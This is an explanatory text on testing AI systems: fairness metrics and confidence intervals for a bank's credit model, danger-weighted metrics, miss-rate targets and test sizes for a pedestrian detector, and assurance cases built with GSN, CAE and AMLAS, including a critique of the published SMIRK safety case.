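A narrow target interval is only useful if the bank has enough data to test it. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends passing a model only if the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance. In the example, the measured gaps are zero, but the 95% intervals are

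- ±3.2 points for people who would repay, which passes
- ±6.8 points for people who would not, which is inconclusive.

The bank needs about 10,000 applications, nearly 17 months' worth, to have an 80% chance of passing when the true gaps are zero. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) likewise finds that when the true gap is close to the tolerance, audits often need many samples and may end without a result.

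Estimates for smaller groups are still imprecise. About 500 of the 10,000 applications would come from people under 25. If 150 of these applicants would not repay, the interval for those 150 is still about ±6.6 points. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) considers uncertainty and group size as well as the gap, so it may recommend collecting more data or continuing to monitor instead of changing the model.

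Approval rates can be equal across sexes and across age groups but differ for combinations of the two. Suppose the bank approves 80% of young women and older men who would repay, and 100% of young men and older women who would. If the four groups are equally large, the rate is 90% for each sex and each age group. But small groups can also show gaps by chance. Four age bands, two sexes and five regions of origin divide 2,000 applicants into 40 groups, with an average of 50 people each. If 35 people in each group would repay and their true approval rate is 90% in every group, the lowest observed rate will typically be about 78%. The bank should therefore retest the worst group on new data before acting. It should also name the group, because two audits can report the same worst result for different groups (*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, 2025).

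Often the bank won't know who belongs to which group. American lenders estimate race from surnames and addresses. If such a method puts 15% of each group in the wrong group, and these mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, the measured gap in approvals shrinks from 14 points to 9.8. The system would pass the ten-point rule because of errors in the group labels.

### The training data

The catalogue also requires a metric and a target interval for bias in the training data, or a reason for not examining the data more closely. Equal default rates would be a poor target, because the data contain only people the bank lent money to. If the bank trained a new model on the loans in the example, the repayment rates in the training data would be 94.7% and 87.1%. This 7.6-point gap is much smaller than the 20-point gap among all applicants.

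Two better metrics are each group's share of the data and the accuracy of its repayment records. Group B makes up 50% of the applicants and 45% of the loans, a ratio of 0.9, and the bank might accept anything above 0.8. The bank could also check 500 records from each group by hand and require the error rates to differ by less than two percentage points. A group can meet the ratio target and still have too few records to learn from, so the bank should also set a minimum number of records per group.

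### What an assessor should expect to read

A justification dated before the test might read:

> The main risk is that the system refuses reliable borrowers more often in one group than in another. Lending to people who cannot repay also harms them. The bank therefore uses equalised odds, and allows a gap between groups of up to five percentage points in the approval rate for people who would repay and in the rate for people who would not. Five points would mean 30 extra refusals among 600 reliable borrowers. Demographic parity would require at least 160 loans to people in group B who would not repay, and predictive parity would allow the bank to refuse many more reliable borrowers in one group. The bank will report both, and will review the model's inputs if the ratio of approval rates falls below 0.8. It will also check calibration within each group. The test uses 10,000 applications that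 were not used to build the model, and the system passes if the 95% confidence intervals for both gaps lie entirely within five points. For smaller groups, the bank will report the intervals and treat unclear results as unresolved. Outcomes for refused applicants come from credit bureau records, and the bank will repeat the calculation assuming that twice as many of them would have repaid. The bank has compared interest rates, payment holidays and debt collection between the groups, but it cannot rule out that discrimination elsewhere, such as in hiring, affects repayment.

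An assessor can still dispute the five points, or ask why the bank didn't consult applicants. The credit bureau records deserve the closest look, because refused applicants who never got a loan elsewhere don't appear in them. If group B has more such people, the bank may be undercounting group B's reliable borrowers, which would make the system look fairer in the test than it is.

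## Choosing metrics and target values for a pedestrian detector

The carmaker's objective is for the detector to report pedestrians in the car's path early enough for the car to stop. Unlike the bank, the carmaker can check every answer, but dangerous errors must be so rare that an ordinary test may not contain any.

### Metrics for the four reliability areas

For four of the reliability areas in the catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues, the carmaker could start with these metrics:

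| Risk area | Metric | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cases | Recall | Share of pedestrians that the detector finds | Which pedestrians it misses |
| | Precision | Share of reported boxes that contain a pedestrian | How long each false alarm lasts |
| | Intersection over union (IoU) | Overlap of the reported box and the true box, divided by the total area they cover | Whether the error makes the person seem nearer or farther away |
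| | Average precision | Area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence cut-off falls | Performance at the one cut-off the car uses |
| | Domain coverage | Share of planned combinations of conditions that occur in the data | Conditions that nobody planned for |
| Robustness | Recall under disturbance | Recall at each level of rain, blur or occlusion | Disturbances missing from the test |
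| Intercepting errors | Detection rate and false alarm rate | How often a monitor flags unusable and usable images | Unusable inputs of a kind missing from the test |
| Uncertainty estimation | Expected calibration error | Average gap between confidence and the share of correct boxes | Missed pedestrians, who have no box |

Testers often count a pedestrian as found if the IoU is at least 0.5. Suppose the true box is 20 pixels wide and 50 pixels tall. A reported box that covers only the upper half and one that covers the whole true box but is twice as wide both have an IoU of 0.5. If the car estimates distance from where the feet touch the road, the first box makes the person seem farther away, while the second is mostly harmless. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) also argues that overlap measures treat many kinds of error alike, even when a box fails to cover the side of a nearby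 obstacle that faces the car.

Recall and precision both depend on the confidence cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the detector finds more pedestrians but produces more false alarms, which can make the car brake unnecessarily. The carmaker should therefore set the cut-off first and report both metrics at that value.

The catalogue's simplest coverage metric divides the application domain into cells and checks whether each cell contains data. For example, four distances, three light levels, four kinds of weather, three degrees of occlusion and four kinds of pedestrian give 576 cells. One image per cell achieves full coverage but gives almost no information about the miss rate in any cell. For a detector used on open streets, Poretschkin and colleagues also require a strategy for handling new situations during operation, such as logging them.

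For robustness, the catalogue allows a different target interval for each level of disturbance. This is better than a single average, in which good results in drizzle can hide poor results in heavy rain. The disturbances in the test should also vary more than those in training. A network trained on images rotated by 90 degrees, for example, may still fail on images rotated by 45 degrees.

False alarms are the main difficulty in detecting inputs outside the domain. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of usable images and the camera takes ten images a second, the driver gets a false warning about every ten seconds. The carmaker could have the monitor warn only after several suspicious images in a row, but this delays the warning, and the catalogue also requires a limit on response time. To test the monitor on unfamiliar inputs, the developer can remove one kind of image from the training data, such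 as night images, retrain the network on the rest and check whether the monitor flags the removed images.

To calculate the expected calibration error, the tester sorts the reported boxes into groups by confidence:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ/*n*) × |*a*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|.

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of boxes in group *i*, *n* is the total, *a*ᵢ is the share of correct boxes in the group and *c*ᵢ is their average confidence. Opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose the detector reports 90% confidence for every box, but is right for 80% of boxes around people in bright clothes and 100% of the others. If the two groups are equally large, the calibration error is zero. Poretschkin and colleagues therefore recommend checking calibration separately for groups like these.

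### Why average precision is a poor safety metric

Average precision treats all pedestrians equally. Suppose two detectors process recordings of 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 20 are in the car's path.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of 980 people away from the path | 100 | 80 |
| Missed, of 20 people in the path | 0 | 10 |
| Recall for all pedestrians | 90% | 91% |
| Recall for pedestrians in the path | 100% | 50% |

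If the detectors produce similar false alarms, B will usually also have the higher average precision, even though it misses half of the people the car could hit.

Benchmarks can make this worse by leaving out some pedestrians. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) shows that the usual test subset of CityPersons, a collection of street images, can exclude a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. *The missing link* (2021) proposes counting only misperceptions that are hazardous in a given situation. This requires a definition of "hazardous", and researchers have tried several.

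### Metrics that weight errors by danger

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025; first presented at a conference in 2020) combines the quality and timing of detections into one score with five grades, from "insufficient" to "excellent". This score can rank results differently from recall. One test had a recall of 0.50 and a safety score of 0.47, while another had a lower recall (0.35) but a higher safety score (0.58).

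In *From Evaluation to Verification*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues at Bosch and two research institutes used distance as a simple stand-in for danger. They tested a network on 1,196 pedestrians in a driving simulator, at distances of 2 to 120 metres. Their metric is the greatest distance within which the IoU for every pedestrian is at least a chosen value. It was 54 metres for an IoU of 0.15 and 33 metres for 0.5. This metric is much closer to what a carmaker needs than an average is, but the scenes were all in daylight with unchanging weather.

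*Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems* (Lyssenko, Gladisch et al., 2022) uses real recordings and selects dangerous encounters by the time left before a possible collision. Two networks that performed comparably on ordinary measures differed significantly in the number of critical scenarios. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) uses movement between successive images to find dangerous missed detections without extra labels.

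German industry worked on the wider safety argument in KI Absicherung, a €41 million project with 24 partners that ran from July 2019 to June 2022. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, the partners, led by Volkswagen, agreed on a method for finding, measuring and reducing weaknesses in AI functions and using the results as evidence.

More recent metrics express danger in physical terms. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard the car would have to brake because of a miss. For a stationary pedestrian at distance *R*, a car with speed *v* and reaction time *t* needs a deceleration of

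*a* = *v*² / (2(*R* − *vt*)).

At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second, the car must brake at 5.3 m/s² to avoid a collision if the detector first reports the pedestrian at 25 metres, and at 7.4 m/s² if it first reports the pedestrian at 20 metres. The carmaker assumed that the car can brake at 6 m/s² on a wet road, so on that surface it would hit the pedestrian only if detection came at 20 metres.

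Kaul and colleagues measure the severity of a false alarm by multiplying the average unnecessary braking by its duration, which gives the speed lost. In one data set, a system called CenterPoint detected more nonexistent cars than another called AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but its false alarms would have reduced speed by about a third less in total. Across two data sets, 65% to 93% of all errors fell below the thresholds for critical errors.

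The method also overstates some dangers because it ignores lanes. In one data set, about 90% of the missed cars rated critical were not in the path of the car using the detector. Kaul and colleagues recommend the metrics for finding cases to examine, not for certifying safety. They tested the metrics on cars and trucks, so a carmaker would have to repeat the work for pedestrians, who can change direction much faster.

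In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) allow for such movements. Their rule marks a pedestrian as critical if the area the person could reach overlaps the area the car could reach, or if the person is already on the road close ahead. They used simulated accidents to compare it with older rules. Recall here is the share of critical pedestrians that a rule marks as critical.

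| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Time to accident | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| Responsibility-sensitive safety (minimum distances) | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| New rule | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

The new rule has the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. But a carmaker that used it to decide which pedestrians count in a safety test would leave out more than half of the critical ones. A rule that includes too many people is safer for this purpose than one that includes too few. One of the two methods for labelling the data also resembles the new rule, which may bias the comparison in the rule's favour.

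None of these metrics has become the standard, and *EPSM* (2025), which covers objects and lanes, states that its score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety. The carmaker can still use them to search for dangerous errors. For the main criterion, it can count *encounters*, in which one pedestrian enters the car's path, and define a miss as reporting the pedestrian too late for the car to stop.

### From acceptable harm to a miss rate

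The carmaker's objective compares the detector with attentive human drivers. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving set a similar condition, a "positive risk balance", meaning that automated driving must cause less risk than human driving. *Risk Management Core* (2023) applies this condition to a collision at a pedestrian crossing and takes the accepted risk from accident data. Those data include accidents caused by tired and drunk drivers, so a carmaker that promises to match attentive drivers must set the accepted risk lower.

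Suppose attentive drivers seriously injure one pedestrian per 20 million kilometres on the streets in question. The carmaker allows a fifth of this risk for missed pedestrians and keeps the rest for other faults, such as late braking. It then estimates what happens before a miss injures somebody:

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Tolerable serious injuries from misses (*h*) | 1 per 100 million km |
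| Encounters (*e*) | 1 per 100 km |
| The radar backup also fails after a miss (*b*) | 10% |
| The pedestrian cannot get out of the way (*c*) | 20% |
| The collision causes a serious injury (*s*) | 50% |

The tolerable miss rate is

*m* = *h* / (*e* × *b* × *c* × *s*) = 1 in 10,000 encounters.

The car has a million encounters in 100 million kilometres, and one miss in 100 leads to a serious injury. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) examines a similar calculation in an annex of ISO 21448 and warns that even exposure can depend on the system's own decisions. For example, a car that avoids main roads may meet more children.

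The backup's failure rate must be measured on cases in which the detector has already missed somebody. A parked van, for example, can hide a child from both the camera and the radar. If the radar fails in 50% of the cases the detector misses, the target becomes 1 in 50,000, even if the radar rarely fails otherwise. An assessor should look for evidence on such shared causes of failure before accepting the 10% failure rate.

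The carmaker also needs evidence for the share of misses that cause harm. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) models traffic situations involving a vehicle ahead and calculates that only 19.9% of severe perception errors can lead to a failure of the whole vehicle. That figure does not apply to pedestrians, but the carmaker could build a similar model for them.

### How many encounters the test needs

If the true miss rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent encounters is 0.9999ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the carmaker needs

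0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000.

If the test allows some misses, it has to be longer:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Distance at one per 100 km | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 3.0 million km | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 4.7 million km | 31% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 6.3 million km | 39% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 7.8 million km | 46% |

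The last column shows that even a detector twice as good as required will probably fail the shortest test, so that test is a poor choice unless the carmaker expects its detector to be much better than the target.

The carmaker also has to choose the number of allowed misses in advance. Suppose it starts with 30,000 encounters, moves down one row of the table after each miss, and stops as soon as the detector passes. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would then pass about 11% of the time, not 5%.

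A typical research test includes far too few pedestrians to demonstrate a very low miss rate. Lyssenko and colleagues used 1,196 simulated pedestrians. Even if the network had detected all of them, the result would only show that its miss rate was below about 1 in 400.

### Why video images are not independent

A camera that takes ten images a second records 30,000 images in 50 minutes, but these are not 30,000 encounters. If a dark coat hides somebody in one image, it will probably do so in the next. When *k* images show each pedestrian and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, *n* images contain about as much information on the average miss rate as

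*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent images. With 20 images per pedestrian and a correlation of 0.5, 30,000 images are worth about 2,900.

Dependence matters even more when the car combines several images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes an emergency braking system for aircraft that confirms a runway sign only after enough detections in a series of images, and derives the tolerable miss rate per image from the safety target. The carmaker's earlier rule required six detections in a row, which a network with 95% recall per image would achieve at the first attempt in only 74% of encounters, assuming independent errors. Suppose the carmaker now accepts one detection in five images, at the price of more false alarms. The rule then fails only after five misses in a row. If the errors were independent, the probability would be

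0.05⁵ ≈ 1 in 3.2 million.

But suppose the network misses 10% of pedestrians, those in dark clothes, in 41% of images, and everybody else in 1%. The average is still 5%. Even if the errors for each person are independent, the probability of five misses in a row is now

0.1 × 0.41⁵ + 0.9 × 0.01⁵ ≈ 1 in 860.

The probability is about 3,700 times the result of the first calculation and more than ten times the target. The carmaker should therefore count whole encounters and record how often the detector fails on all five images.

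Encounters can also depend on each other. If 500 of them come from one crossing on one sunny afternoon, they provide little evidence about other streets. The carmaker should spread the test over many places, days and cars, and calculate the uncertainty by treating each drive, rather than each encounter, as the unit of analysis.

### Rare conditions and simulated tests

An overall miss rate can hide a much higher miss rate in some conditions. If children at dusk account for 1% of encounters, a test with 30,000 encounters includes about 300 of them. If the detector finds all 300, the test shows only that it misses fewer than about 1% of children at dusk, which is 100 times the overall limit of 1 in 10,000. To show that the detector meets that limit for children at dusk, the carmaker would have to drive about 300 million kilometres in ordinary traffic.

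It can stage more of these encounters on a test track, but it must then weight each condition by its share of ordinary traffic when it calculates the overall miss rate.

Simulation is even cheaper. *SynPeDS* (Stauner, Blank and colleagues, 2022) provides artificial street scenes for analysing the safety of pedestrian detection. A simulator can vary one condition at a time and usually provides exact labels, although its software can contain errors. For example, Lyssenko and colleagues traced an apparent miss at about 52 metres to their own method of drawing bounding boxes, which had combined two people at different distances.

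It is harder to show that the detector behaves the same way on real images as on simulated ones. The carmaker could rebuild 500 real encounters in the simulator and compare the results. Even if the results agreed every time, the true rate of disagreement could still be 0.6%, or 60 times the tolerable miss rate. Simulated encounters are therefore useful for finding weaknesses and choosing what to test on the road, but they cannot replace the 30,000 real ones. The catalogue also requires developers who train on artificial data to test on data from the actual application domain.

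### Using the same test data twice

If the carmaker assigns images to training and test data at random, nearly identical images of the same person will end up in both. Splitting the data by drive avoids this, and splitting it by place also prevents the network from benefiting in the test from streets it was trained on. Poretschkin and colleagues require developers to explain how they prevent such overlaps.

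Repeated testing causes a similar problem. Suppose 20 versions of the detector all have a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 64%. Results on shared test data are related, which lowers this figure, but developers raise it again by studying the misses and correcting them one by one. Like the bank, the carmaker therefore needs fresh data for the final test.

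Gamerdinger and colleagues trained models to predict which road users are critical, and the best one reached an F1 score of 0.94. However, they chose each model's cut-off to maximise the F1 score on the test data instead of using fresh data, so the reported scores are probably somewhat too high.

### A proposed index of statistical confidence

Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, propose a general procedure for deciding whether a measured result is good enough. It has four steps:

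1. Agree on the lowest acceptable value with the people responsible for the application.
2. Draw a test sample that represents the important groups in their real proportions.
3. Resample the test results 1,000 times, with replacement, and calculate a 95% confidence interval. Statisticians call this *bootstrapping*.
4. Divide the distance from the average to the lowest acceptable value by the distance from the average to the lower end of the interval.

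An index above 1 means the whole interval lies above the limit. Albertini and colleagues call an index below 1 unacceptable and an index above 2 excellent. For a metric such as the miss rate, where lower is better, they use the upper end of the interval and the highest acceptable value.

They tried the procedure on two industrial systems. One estimates the free space on the cargo decks of oil platforms and had to be right for at least 70% of images. It was right for 35 of 42 (83%, with an interval from 71.4% to 92.9%), so its index was 1.12. The other detects credit card fraud and had to find at least 98% of cases. It found 99.1%, and its index was 1.98. Four experts, two of whom were responsible for the systems, found the procedure useful, though one doubted that the index adds much when a result is clearly good or bad.

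The procedure encourages teams to set a limit and report uncertainty, but bootstrapping can be too optimistic with small samples. For the 42 images, an exact binomial calculation gives a 95% interval with a lower bound of 68.6%. With that lower bound, the index would be about 0.9 and the system would fail.

The published interval for the fraud result is 98.6% to 99.7%. Resampling the 9,033 fraud cases independently would give a much narrower interval, about 98.9% to 99.3%, so an assessor should ask how the developer calculated the published one before relying on the index.

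Bootstrapping fails in the most important case for the pedestrian detector, when a test contains no misses. Every resample then contains none either, so the interval has zero width and the index requires a division by zero, whether the test covered 100 encounters or 30,000. The carmaker should use the binomial calculation for its miss rate and keep bootstrapping for more frequent errors, such as misses in single images, where it can resample whole drives.

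## Building the assurance case

A detector that reported every pedestrian in time in 30,000 encounters has passed its test, but this result alone does not show that the car is safe enough. In the assurance case, the carmaker also has to explain where the limit of 1 in 10,000 came from, show that the test streets resemble those its customers use, and describe what happens if the camera fails.

### Two notations

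An assurance case can be ordinary text, but engineers often draw it as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two usual notations are Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the three elements of CAE:

- a *claim* is a statement about a property of something, and is either true or false
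- an *argument* is the rule that leads from the evidence, or from lower claims, to the claim
- *evidence* is a document or other item that establishes facts, such as a test report

GSN has more elements, each with its own symbol:

| GSN element | Symbol | Role | Nearest CAE element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | States a claim | Claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Explains how lower goals support a higher one | Argument |
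| Solution | Circle | Points to the evidence | Evidence |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Gives the conditions under which a goal applies | None |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | States something that the argument relies on without proving it | None |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | Gives the reason for a goal or strategy | None |
| Undeveloped | Diamond | Marks a part that still lacks support | None |

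In the basic form of CAE, writers put contexts, assumptions and justifications into the text of the claims and arguments. GSN makes them easier to find. But a GSN diagram can have a solution, such as a test report, directly under a goal, and readers then have to guess why the report supports the goal's claim.

### The pedestrian detector as an argument

In GSN, the top of the carmaker's argument might read:

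- Goal: of the pedestrians who enter the car's path, the application reports at most 1 in 10,000 too late for the car to stop.
- Context: the car drives in cities at up to 50 km/h, but not in snow or thick fog. It reacts within half a second and brakes at 6 m/s².
- Justification: the limit follows from the number of serious injuries per kilometre that the carmaker accepts.
- Strategy: consider each cause of a late report separately.
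- Assumption: the four sub-claims cover every cause.

The carmaker then divides the permitted late reports among the causes:

| Sub-claim | Late reports allowed per 100,000 encounters | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds people in clear images | 5 | No late report in 57,000 ordinary encounters | The test streets resemble the customers' streets |
| The model finds people despite rain or a dirty lens | 3 | No late report in 5,000 such encounters | One encounter in 20 happens in these conditions |
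| The application notices unusable images and makes the car slow down | 1 | It did so in all 300 tests with a blinded or blocked camera | Images become unusable in 1 encounter in 1,000 |
| The embedding passes detections on in time | 1 | It did so in all 29 tests with deliberate faults | Such faults affect 1 encounter in 10,000 |

The allowances add up to 10 per 100,000, which is the limit in the main claim. Each test is just large enough to support its allowance with 95% confidence.

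The argument depends on its assumptions as much as on the test results. Suppose one encounter in ten happens in rain or with a dirty lens, instead of one in 20. The tests show only that the detector is late in at most 6 in 10,000 of these encounters, so they could cause six late reports per 100,000 encounters instead of three. The total could then be almost 13, and the main claim would no longer follow even though the detector passed every test.

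Splitting the claim by cause lets the carmaker see which team has to fix a fault, but it also makes the limits stricter. The 30,000 encounters that would support the overall limit are too few for the first sub-claim. The carmaker also needs a separate branch for its fairness objective.

### Defending the metric

The result for rain, no late reports in 5,000 encounters, supports its sub-claim only if the carmaker can defend three further claims:

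- Metric: late reports per encounter reflect the danger to people. A pedestrian is in danger if the car cannot stop, however many single images the detector got right.
- Threshold: 6 in 10,000 is low enough. It follows from the allowance for this cause and from the share of encounters in these conditions.
- Test data: the 5,000 encounters resemble the rain and dirt that customers will meet, and nobody used them to develop the detector.

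If the carmaker collected all 5,000 encounters in drizzle, it has a good metric and a good threshold but no support for heavy rain.

These claims belong next to the link between the test result and the sub-claim. In CAE, the writer can include them in the argument. In GSN, a short reason can go in a justification, but a claim that needs its own evidence, such as the one about the test data, should become another goal.

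*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides an argument pattern in which the team explains, in a justification, how it turned a safety requirement into something it can test on a model. The team then claims, in a separate goal, that the result is still faithful to the original requirement, and supports this claim with expert reviews or simulations. The pattern also marks places where the team has to argue separately that the data and the training were good enough.

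Hawkins and colleagues consider this translation necessary because nobody can measure risk directly on a model. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is far more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph, although each counts as one error.

### The same reasoning in prose

Poretschkin and colleagues call the second phase of their procedure the development of a "safeguarding argumentation". They ask for text and tables instead of a diagram, but the parts correspond closely:

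| Assurance case | Fraunhofer catalogue |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The application is trustworthy enough across all dimensions |
| Context | AI profile and application domain |
| Sub-claims | Objectives and criteria in each risk area |
| Justifications | Reasons for the metrics and target intervals |
| Evidence | Documentation, test reports and process descriptions |
| Argument | Overall assessment of each risk area, then the summary of each dimension |

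Prose suits questions of degree, such as whether a small gap in one area is tolerable, and a bank's lawyers can read it without learning a notation. A diagram makes it easier to see that a criterion has no evidence, or that two criteria rely on the same test report. A team can get both advantages by finishing the file in prose, then drawing a diagram of it and labelling each box with the catalogue's identifiers.

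### What the embedding has to prove

The last two sub-claims for the detector depend largely on the embedding. The catalogue covers this in its risk area for functional safety, where the developer has to show that the application detects errors and then reacts safely.

The embedding can check inputs as well as outputs. It can report a broken camera, count dead pixels, or compare the detector's output with earlier images or with a distance sensor. For each kind of fault, the developer specifies how often the embedding may fail to detect it and how long detection may take.

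After detecting a fault, the application can respond in two ways. *Fault tolerance* means keeping its basic function going during a short failure. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a car whose estimate of an object's position has become too uncertain. The car can briefly rely on the last known distance if that was large enough for its speed; otherwise it should brake. If the application cannot correct the fault and can no longer operate safely, it has to enter a *fail-safe state*, which keeps the damage as low as possible even if the application stops working. A robot vacuum cleaner can switch itself off, but a driverless car in traffic may have to slow down gradually and warn other drivers.

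The developer has to list the faults in a table and assign at least one response to each. The carmaker's table might include:

| Fault | How the application notices | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The camera loses up to three images | Gap in the image numbers | Fault tolerance: use the last known positions |
| Low sun blinds the camera | Brightness check | Fail-safe: slow down and ask the person in the driver's seat to take over |
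| The camera stops working | No signal | Fail-safe: brake gradually to a stop with the hazard lights on |
| The detector reports more people than the embedding can process | Count above a fixed limit | Fault tolerance: process the nearest people first and slow down |

An assessor should question the first response, because three images take 0.3 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in that time. A child who steps out during those 0.3 seconds has no last known position, so the carmaker has to include this delay in its calculation of late reports.

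The developer tests the responses by triggering the faults. Before the application goes into operation, a final test in the real car has to cover all the safety functions and how they work together. If the protection requirement is high, the application also needs a stop function that overrides everything else and stays active until somebody resets it. According to the catalogue, a sudden shutdown can itself be dangerous, so users need instructions on when to use the stop function.

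Finally, if a monitor in the AI component and a check in the embedding back each other up, the developer has to show that their failures are only weakly correlated. Suppose each misses 10% of unusable images. If their failures are independent, both miss 1% of them, which is just low enough for the carmaker's sub-claim. If low sun makes both fail on the same images, the figure could be as high as 10%. Poretschkin and colleagues do not say how weak the correlation must be, so the developer has to work this out from the target.

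The carmaker can run both checks on the same images and count how many get past both, but the count depends on which images it chooses. Either check can easily detect a cap over the lens, so testing with capped lenses would reveal little about how the checks perform in low sun.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. It has six stages, and each ends with an argument pattern that the team fills in for its own system.

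| Stage | What the team does | For the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet | Takes the radar backup into account when it sets the detector's share |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns these into requirements for performance and robustness, and validates them | Limits late reports per encounter, with a separate limit for rain |
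| 3. Data management | Specifies and collects relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | Keeps separate data for development, internal tests and verification |
| 4. Model learning | Trains the model, tests it internally and records the reasons for its design | Explains the choice of network and confidence cut-off |
| 5. Model verification | Tests the model independently, on data that had no influence on training | Has a separate team run the encounter tests |
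| 6. Model deployment | Installs the model, tests it in the system and shows that the system handles its errors | Tests the monitor, the fault responses and the complete car |

The team may have to return to earlier stages. For example, if the detector fails in heavy rain during stage 5, the team may have to collect more data, or it may find that the requirement itself was wrong.

Hawkins and colleagues limit AMLAS to the machine learning component. The team takes the system's safety requirements, including the acceptable risk, from the wider safety process and records the assumption that they are correct. The safety case for the whole car has to support this assumption, because if the carmaker had accepted too many injuries at the start, it could complete all six stages properly and still end up with an unsafe car. AMLAS is also mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and stop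 learning before use, as both the detector and the bank's model do.

### SMIRK, a complete case from 2022

Companies seldom publish their safety cases in full. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) followed AMLAS and published their entire safety case, including the code and the data. As far as they knew, it was the first completely open safety case for a machine-learning component in a driver assistance system.

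SMIRK is an emergency brake for a simulated car. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A monitor then rejects the detection if it looks too different from the training data, and a few simple rules check that the result is physically plausible. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can. SMIRK works only on country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even with this narrow scope, the assurance case needed all 34 of the documents and data sets that AMLAS prescribes.

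Borg and colleagues identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" when nobody is there. Missing a pedestrian is more likely to kill somebody, but the driver can still brake. The driver can do nothing about ghost braking, so the team set requirements for both hazards.

One company led the model's development, and engineers from another tested it on 208,884 new images. These showed a woman in business clothes, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which had appeared in the training data.

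| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% (written requirement) or 3% (test report) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

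The network alone made too many false detections, and the monitor corrected this. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all the requirements, but the limit for sequences changed from 1% in the requirements to 3% in the test results. With the monitor, SMIRK meets only the 3% limit, so neither version meets every requirement as written.

In the detailed results, the monitor removed 307 false detections within 80 metres but also rejected 2,762 correct ones, all within 50 metres of the car. About 92% of the wrongly rejected detections were images of the construction worker. With the monitor, SMIRK missed him in 3.8% of his images, compared with 0.13% for the woman. The training data contained three adults in casual or business clothes, so the monitor may have treated his work clothes as unfamiliar. In operation, once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of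 the encounter, even if the rejection was wrong.

The tests of the complete system did not reveal this problem. The team chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK began braking immediately in all 25 and prevented 23 collisions. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit the pedestrian at almost full speed. SMIRK still met the main safety requirement, which was to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian was imminent.

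The weakest part of the case is the defence of the thresholds. The 93% threshold came from an illustrative example in AMLAS. Borg and colleagues checked in simulations that it worked for SMIRK, but they did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries. The metric is also hard to interpret, because the total includes images without a pedestrian. Among images with one, SMIRK with its monitor was right in 98.0%, not 94.4%. The GSN diagrams have places for such explanations, but the accompanying written arguments mostly list the supporting documents.

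Borg and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The simulated scenes hardly varied apart from moving clouds, and every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The monitor was so unreliable at close range that they switched it off within ten metres. They also state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The case is most useful as a worked example, and they published enough detail for outsiders to find problems that its conclusion does not mention.

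### Templates and standards since SMIRK

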